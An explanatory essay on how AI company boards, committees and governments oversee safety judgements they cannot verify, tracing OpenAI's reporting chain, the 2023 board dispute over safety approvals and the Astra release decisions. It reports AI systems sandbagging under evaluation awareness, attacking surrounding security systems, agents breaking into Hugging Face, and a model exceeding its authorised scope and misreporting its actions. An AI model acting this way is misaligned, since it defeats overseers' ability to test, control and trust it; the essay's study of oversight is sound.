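# How AI company boards and governments oversee technical judgements they cannot verify

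## Why overseers cannot check the judgements they rely on

Before companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a large AI model, their staff test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The staff make capability judgements about what the model can and cannot yet do, and safety judgements that the risk from the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable.

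Authority over the release often lies with other people, such as directors, trustees, regulators, courts and legislators. An overseer is a person or body that has authority over a company's decisions but is outside its technical staff. Overseers rarely run the tests themselves. They act on the information they receive, so it matters how much assurance they have, meaning the degree of justified confidence that a check gives in a claim.

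### One judgement on its way up

OpenAI has published enough detail about its chain of reporting to trace a single judgement through it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Suppose the judgement is that a new model does not reach this threshold.

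Engineers start with automated tests that stand in for the real task, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work or acquiring materials. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best supporting software they have, and compare its scores with thresholds they set beforehand. By the end, they know a good deal that no summary will include, such as which tests were unreliable and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance.

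They put the scores, with any observations they think noteworthy, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. A yes or no finding leaves out much of the doubt in the evidence. A "no" also gets the least scrutiny, so a mistaken "no" is the error that anyone else is least likely to review. If the scores stayed below the marks, the group may recommend no further action, and OpenAI commits to outside testing of a capability only where it decides that a release warrants it and such testing is feasible.

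The recommendation and its reasons go to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. By this stage, the decision-maker is two steps removed from the raw evidence. Launch dates and competitors may also influence the decision, and a later reader who sees only the approval cannot separate their influence from that of the technical judgement.

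OpenAI promises the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the committee has to know what to ask for, because OpenAI does not promise to send it the Capabilities Report without a request. The reports it does demand come from the executives whose decision it is reviewing.

Governments are even further removed from the tests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian rules, staff record the results of risk assessments in a model report. A regulator who reads one sees the company's account of tests that the company chose. The public may see less, since OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety.

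Even the first link in this chain can be hard to see from outside. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. The company was also rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Four obstacles

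Many directors would struggle to judge the full Capabilities Report even if they received it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) pointed out that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, and argued that they need an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team. Lack of expertise is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since a board can recruit or hire specialists. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices*.

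Overseers need both technical expertise and access to the work behind a judgement. An expert who sees only the conclusion is not much better able to check it than a layperson, because they cannot tell whether the tests were thorough and cannot ask about a failed experiment they have never heard of.

The claim itself may also be hard to prove. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but proving that it cannot would require testing every possible attempt. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 trials under the same conditions, standard statistics put its true success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the task, prompts and tools tested, and a more skilled user may have better prompts or tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

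Failure on a well-chosen simple test can rule a capability out, because a model that cannot do an easy part of a job cannot do the whole job. OpenAI relies on some tests in this way. But this works only if the testers got the model's best performance, which an overseer is badly placed to know. OpenAI also says it has taken the more cautious approach of treating some models as past a threshold, without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule that out. This shifts the burden of proof but may lead to unnecessary safeguards, and the company's own staff still decide when a possibility has been "ruled out".

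Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can make its test behaviour unrepresentative. For instance, it might score worse on a dangerous task in a test than it would in use, which researchers call sandbagging. Schuett and his co-authors treated models "pretending" to be safe as a future possibility. By November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) could cite joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. OpenAI's stated remedy is to find test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Without such a remedy, competent and honest engineers can unknowingly report a wrong result to their overseers.

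Models also change after approval. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, which is about companies that use AI systems rather than build them, describes how an approval can stay on file while an update or a new data source changes what the system does. She wants boards to treat such changes as possible reasons to reopen the approval. Developers face the same problem. OpenAI says it will decide at least every six months whether to update the model report for its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

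### Why companies build walls

Compartmentation means restricting information to named people who need it, inside or outside an organisation. AI companies have good reasons to do this. They need to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They also want to keep their training methods from rivals. Some safety findings are themselves dangerous, because a precise account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone who wanted to do the same.

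OpenAI limits access by job and need to know, and logs and reviews that access. Its newer governance document adds multi-person approval for access to weights, staff screening, and limits on who may use unreleased models. Employees can get a summary of test results under the Preparedness Framework on request, with limits for highly sensitive material. Such controls work by restricting access to a few people, who seldom include directors or regulators. Giving them access would increase the risk of leaks.

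But a company with an embarrassing result could give the same reasons for silence, and an overseer who cannot see the material cannot tell whether those reasons are genuine. Outside specialists face the same limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from one group of assessors on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved staff and could not read the internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

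### Forms of check, from weakest to strongest

What separates one kind of check from another is how much of the evidence stays in the company's hands.

| Form of check | What the overseer or outsider has | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The conclusion | Everything behind it |
| Documents | The company's written argument and selected evidence | Whether the selection is fair and the tests were sound |
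| Outside review of the company's evidence | The underlying results, in whole or in part | Whether the company ran the tests well and handed over everything relevant |
| Evidence the outsider produces | Results from the outsider's own tests | Whether the model supplied is the one in use, and whether it behaves normally under test |
| Continuing access | Systems, records and staff over a period of time | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

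OpenAI recently published figures for its models' perplexity over time, which outsiders have to take on trust. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text, and OpenAI proposed it as a basis for industry-wide limits on capability. InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that the figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them, though the figures may well be right.

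The two most important kinds of document are risk reports and safety cases. A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both are more useful than a bare conclusion because a reader can challenge the reasoning. A reviewer who also sees the underlying results can catch conclusions that the data do not support, but will find it much harder to notice a test that nobody ran.

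That gap is the reason to let outsiders produce their own evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, or add evidence to them. An outsider who designs the test can try something the company did not think of.

Continuing access lets outside evaluators see more. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to some internal systems and staff. Apollo Research, for example, has agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved partway through training, depending on the evaluation. Assessors face more limits on publishing what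 employees tell them. Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, require an employee attestation, which is the company's formal confirmation of what an employee said, before Apollo may publish it. Apollo can publish without an attestation if it establishes the finding independently, and it may disclose the refusal if OpenAI declines to attest.

The ranking applies to checks of similar scope. A regulator may learn less from four months on one narrow question than from a week with all the evidence.

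### What a second opinion is worth: an invented example

The numbers here are invented. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, so the chance that any one of them is unsafe starts at 10%. A company's team reports "safe" for 95% of the safe models and, by mistake, for 40% of the unsafe ones. It therefore clears 855 safe models and 40 unsafe ones. For an overseer holding a "safe" report, the chance that the model is unsafe is now

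40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

The report has cut the estimated risk by more than half. If the team is less careful, or under more pressure, and clears 90% of the unsafe models, the estimate becomes 90 / (90 + 855), or about 9.5%, and the overseer has learned almost nothing. The two reports look identical, but how much a report tells the overseer depends on how often the team clears an unsafe model. An overseer can seldom observe that rate, because many such mistakes come to light only after something goes wrong.

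An independent reviewer could also check the models that the better team assesses. If the reviewer says "safe" for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, the reviewer will clear about 770 safe models and 12 unsafe ones out of the 895 that the team cleared. The chance that a model is unsafe falls from 4.5% with the team's approval alone to about 1.5% with both approvals. If the team clears a model and the reviewer does not, that chance rises to about a quarter.

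A reviewer who repeats the team's verdict clears the same 895 models, so the chance stays at 4.5% however eminent the reviewer is. It falls to 1.5% only if the reviewer and the team make their mistakes independently. Real reviewers are usually only partly independent. Someone who reads the company's own test results inherits any flaw in those tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may mislead both the company and the outside reviewer.

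Nine cases follow, seven from AI and two from older fields. For each, we ask who made the judgement, what the overseer saw, what others withheld and why, and what any check found.

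## OpenAI's board and the safety approvals it was told about, 2022–2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Three of its six members worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman. They said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days they agreed to take him back.

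Part of the dispute was about what Altman had told the directors about safety approvals. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents and sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The testimony depends on what witnesses remember. Sutskever, for example, testified that other directors were open to merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic just after Altman's dismissal, but Toner publicly disputed his memory of this, as Marketing AI Institute reported. Other details come from journalism, mainly a book by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* and an April 2026 investigation in the *New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

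### What the directors heard, and what they missed

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor, had a joint safety panel to review models before release. (Witnesses call it the safety board, which is easy to confuse with the board of directors.) In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account.

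In the *New Yorker*'s version, Toner requested documentation and found that the most controversial features did not have approval. This account comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which relays a thread by Farrow.

McCauley confirmed part of this under oath. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which a lawyer asked her whether Altman's statement about the three enhancements was one of the incidents behind the dismissal, and she answered that it "was a factor". Her answer shows that the episode mattered to her, but it is weaker evidence of exactly what Altman said or whether he knew it was wrong, because the lawyer was the one who described the statement. The panel's own records would be better evidence, but the press accounts describe only what Toner found.

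The directors needed no knowledge of machine learning to check Altman's claim, since anyone who saw the panel's records could tell within minutes whether it had approved a feature. Judging whether the feature was safe is much harder, and the discrepancy is weak evidence about safety because the panel might have gone on to approve the other two. Even with a genuine approval, the directors would have been relying on the panel's methods, which Toner described in her testimony as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

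Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the panel's clearance. Someone told McCauley about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the *New Yorker* investigation. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted that Microsoft at first denied running the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. They cited the episode as a sign that OpenAI put profit before safety.

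McCauley testified that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another factor in his dismissal. How much this counts against him depends on when he learned of the test. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not hear of it at the time. If Altman still did not know about it at the meeting, he concealed nothing, but the directors would still have had a problem because they relied on him for news of the company and he had missed a breach that somebody else knew about.

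A simpler omission concerned the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner testified she learned of from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, which is a reason for caution, but her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's on this point.

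This is the weakest of the three as a complaint about safety. OpenAI staff reportedly expected a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. A chief executive could reasonably have thought the launch did not need the board's attention.

### One main channel of information

The directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew about OpenAI. He told them what the safety panel had decided, and the panel does not appear to have reported to them directly. The outside directors did not work at the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled seeing one of them, McCauley, at the offices about as often as there were board meetings, and said he had not often dealt with her or Toner in 2023.

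The directors could therefore test what Altman said about the company only by asking for the documents behind a statement or by hearing from other executives in private. Both are difficult, because a director usually needs some reason to doubt a statement before asking for proof, and executives who speak up are criticising the person who decides whether they keep their jobs. Toner said that two executives eventually described experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before", according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*.

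The directors could also check claims about themselves by asking each other. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. McCauley testified that Altman then misreported her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. There was real unhappiness with Toner on the board, though. Sutskever testified that he found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

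Much of what the directors learned came to them by chance. Other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which backs young companies. He emailed Altman and the other directors about it, and the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund, according to Toner's deposition. Altman said he did not benefit from it. The news about India came from a remark after a meeting, and the news about ChatGPT came from social media. Directors who learn things this way cannot tell how much they are still missing. Toner's request for the approval documents, by contrast, was a check the board could have repeated for every approval.

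If the directors had routinely received copies of the panel's decisions directly, they would have seen the discrepancy without first having to suspect Altman. The copies would also have protected him from suspicion whenever his account was right. Under American company law, directors have a duty to maintain some system for monitoring serious risks, which the Boeing case covers. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee only later.

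Without such a system, one wrong statement casts doubt on all the others. Toner said Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, but after years of such incidents the directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the board could not know how well they worked.

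Of the directors who turned against Altman, only Sutskever worked at the company and could see for himself what happened there. This made him a second source of information on the board, but he did not speak up until he thought the other directors would listen. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

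Altman also had some influence over who joined the board. Before the dismissal, the directors discussed adding an AI safety specialist, and the candidates they discussed included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. A specialist could have asked the panel better questions about its tests. But for the three enhancements, the directors already had enough expertise and lacked only the record.

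### Evidence from Sutskever and Murati

Toner testified that the process leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. The outside directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

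Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her later testimony, in which she described her general worry about Altman as his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". One section of the memo gave a safety approval as an example. According to Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety panel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that his statement was false.

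The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, and McCauley testified that the directors had seen screenshots about this incident too. This complaint is probably the best supported of those about safety approvals, because both documents from the time and sworn testimony from the person Altman spoke to support it.

Sutskever had checked very little of what the memo said. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose legal advice was in question, and he said he had not. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also claimed that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

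Sutskever said that checking with the people he named "didn't occur to me" because he fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

The directors had therefore come to rely heavily on a second source of information that they had not tested either. Much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so it confirmed her complaints less than it appeared to. The directors also had some evidence of their own, including the approval documents that Toner had asked for and what McCauley had heard about India.

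Secrecy made proper checks difficult. Interviewing Kwon or Lightcap could have alerted Altman, and Sutskever expected him to shut the inquiry down. An outside law firm might have handled the interviews more discreetly, but that would have taken time. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters.

### Why the board could not make the dismissal stick

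The directors could dismiss Altman, but they needed staff and investors to accept the decision. They gave both groups almost no explanation beyond the statement about candour. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

The directors were reluctant to give their reasons, probably partly to protect their sources. Publishing Murati's screenshots would have pointed to her as a source, and they had just made her interim chief executive. The evidence was also partly second-hand and might not have withstood public dispute. By withholding it, the board asked employees and investors to take its conclusion on trust, although the directors had found it unworkable to rely on trust with Altman.

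Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, so the board lost the support of its two most important witnesses, though neither retracted what they had told the directors. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati also wanted Altman back, and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She has since told the *New Yorker* that she stands by what she told the directors. Employees reading the letter in November 2023 had no way to know that two of its signatories had supplied much of the case against Altman.

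At least one other employee also signed the letter for a reason other than Altman's honesty. According to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted, a former employee named Campbell told the jury she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered Altman a new research division to run and discussed hiring most of OpenAI's team. Lightcap estimated in a text message that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Because Microsoft could take on the chief executive and most of the staff, it had little need to wait for the board's evidence.

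Sutskever recalls that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duty to put its mission before the survival of its business, but it gave people with jobs and shares at stake no reason to side with the board.

### OpenAI's reply and the WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a new board took over with Bret Taylor as chair. OpenAI announced in December 2023 that a committee of Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI, the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and gone through more than 30,000 documents by March 2024.

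They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal, according to Best of AI's summary of OpenAI's announcement. Taylor told reporters they had also concluded that the board "acted in good faith", as OODA Loop (2024) reported. Gerut (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that they criticised the directors for not realising how far the dismissal would destabilise the company and for giving Altman no chance to respond. Sutskever's later testimony about unchecked claims supports the second criticism. A reply from Altman or Kwon could have strengthened the case against Altman or removed part of it.

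Toner repeated her account on a podcast in May 2024, and OpenAI responded with a statement from Taylor. According to ITPro, he said the review had found that the directors had not acted out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

This seems to contradict McCauley, who listed several safety approvals among the reasons for the dismissal, but both can be right. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board. The directors complained that Altman had misinformed them about GPT-4's approvals, and they could object to that without believing the model was dangerous. Taylor's list does not include statements to the board, and the review found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down.

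The statement is still easy to misread as meaning that safety played no part. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what they are told about safety checks, even if every product turns out to be safe.

The review is hard to weigh because OpenAI published only a summary. The investigators saw far more evidence than any journalist had at the time, and some of their findings favoured the directors who had dismissed Altman. But outsiders cannot tell how the investigators dealt with the three enhancements, or whether they compared Altman's words with the panel's records. Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* found the investigation produced no written report, although OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted one.

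Former directors have raised other doubts. Zilis testified that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. McCauley questioned whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the dismissal. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his long connection with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge it.

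The trial made more of the evidence public than the review had. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI won, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). But Musk's main allegation was that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so the company's win does not settle whether Altman misled the directors about the safety panel.

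## Board committees and trusts with a say over releases, 2024–2026

After Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, OpenAI's new board set up a committee of directors to review safety decisions, and that committee can now stop a release. Anthropic gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements give independent people more influence over releases, but don't by themselves determine how much of the evidence those people see.

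### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members were board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). They could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's membership might draw scrutiny, since he was helping to oversee his own company's management. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

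The board then added people with technical backgrounds. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, and OpenAI (2024) noted his experience in cybersecurity. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. OpenAI pointed to his research on evaluating the robustness of AI models.

In September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body with Kolter as chair. The other listed members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and Altman and Taylor were no longer listed. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until OpenAI dealt with their safety concerns. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and meet regularly with safety and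 security staff.

OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, its review of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The members reviewed both the test results and the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether the model was fit to launch. This is better than reviewing the results alone, because lenient criteria can make poor results look acceptable. OpenAI did not say whether the members asked for changes.

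### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit public benefit corporation, which is a business with a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit in that plan as a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

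The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have objected to the restructuring. They agreed not to in exchange for undertakings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contain similar terms:

- The committee stays with the Foundation. It can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
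- On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the for-profit company's board.

California also secured a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This sounds stronger than the "visibility into processes" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the memorandum describes the right as consistent with existing practice, and does not say whether the committee must approve every major release in advance. The contract might settle this. OpenAI has to give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

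Under this clause, the chair is entitled to the same information as the for-profit company's directors, including anything extra they receive about safety. If executives never tell those directors about a failed test, the clause gives him no right to learn of it.

Another clause, which could be more useful, requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees in support of the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could perhaps use this clause to have its own specialists question staff or test a model before release, but it would have to choose to do so, because the clause is not specific to safety reviews.

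Delaware's attorney general hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction. California's recorded that it was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. Neither office described any technical check of how well the committee had worked so far. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale of control, not to review a model. Its regular meetings are with senior executives and the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, so it has no scheduled contact with the directors who review safety.

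One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But a committee may win changes in private, and executives may improve a plan because they expect hard questions, neither of which would leave public evidence. The undertakings establish that the committee has power but create no public record of its use, so outsiders cannot tell an influential committee from an inactive one.

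### From test results to the committee

When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff prepare a Safeguards Report in addition to the Capabilities Report on their tests. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It may ask independent experts for an opinion, but does not have to.

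The next table combines the framework with OpenAI's promises of September 2024.

| Stage | What it produces | What the committee receives |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff test the model | Capabilities Report | Regular reports on technical assessments, but no promised copy of this report |
| Staff assess the safeguards | Safeguards Report | No promised copy |
| The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports | A recommendation with reasons, which OpenAI keeps on record | No promised copy |
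| The chief executive or a delegate decides | A decision on release and on any remaining risk | A briefing from company leaders on safety tests for major releases |
| The committee reviews the decision | Questions, demands for reports, or an order to delay or halt | Further reports from executives, if it asks |

Even a fair briefing from executives can leave out important information. For example, if two members of the advisory group thought the safeguards were too weak but the group still recommended release, an executive might in good faith report only the recommendation. The committee would most likely hear about the disagreement in its meetings with safety staff, but those staff work for the chief executive, who also decides whether to renew the advisory group members' one-year terms.

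OpenAI's published rules do not specify whether leaders brief the committee before or after the chief executive decides. A committee briefed beforehand can easily ask for another test, but one briefed afterwards has to overturn a decision that staff and customers may already be acting on. The old board found in 2023 that this can be difficult.

According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. The company presents material changes to the framework to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, but this process does not include a review of any particular model.

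### GPT-6 Astra: a decision to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. The company was already tightening security because its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

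OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical designation on 1 September, the first for any OpenAI model. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to make Astra widely available soon, but to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and include more defenders later.

The capability judgement had strong support. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that benchmark material had leaked into the training data, so the company built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. A committee shown the working attacks could accept the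 designation without much technical debate.

The safety judgement is much harder to check. OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse forbidden cyber requests made using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems that watch for misuse should catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse, but OpenAI did not give a combined figure in the post. A director would want to know that figure and whether the test prompts were as good as a determined attacker's.

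OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the shortcut as a trap would also score zero. OpenAI did not report in the post whether it had checked for this. Kolter would be well placed to ask if someone showed him how the tests worked.

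OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching it, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. By 1 September it had described new safeguards in detail and judged them sufficient, but it did not present them as a written Critical standard.

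In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework, with criteria for launches, that the committee would approve. Under the Preparedness Framework, changes go through the advisory group and the chief executive, with no separate committee vote. OpenAI could reply that detailed safeguards matter more than a document with the right title, but somebody still had to decide that those safeguards were enough. If executives judged both the model and the standard, a committee vote on the standard would have been a valuable check.

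OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group in either post. The posts don't show whether the committee received the two reports, approved the release beforehand, or proposed the limits on access. The committee may have done its job well. Outsiders know its formal powers and the company's reasons, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how the two are related.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision not to release

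Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI held the model back even though it was less lazy than earlier models, a commercially useful improvement.

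Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra 6.1 was more prone to deception than its predecessors. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. Approval of one version can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even when they share a name.

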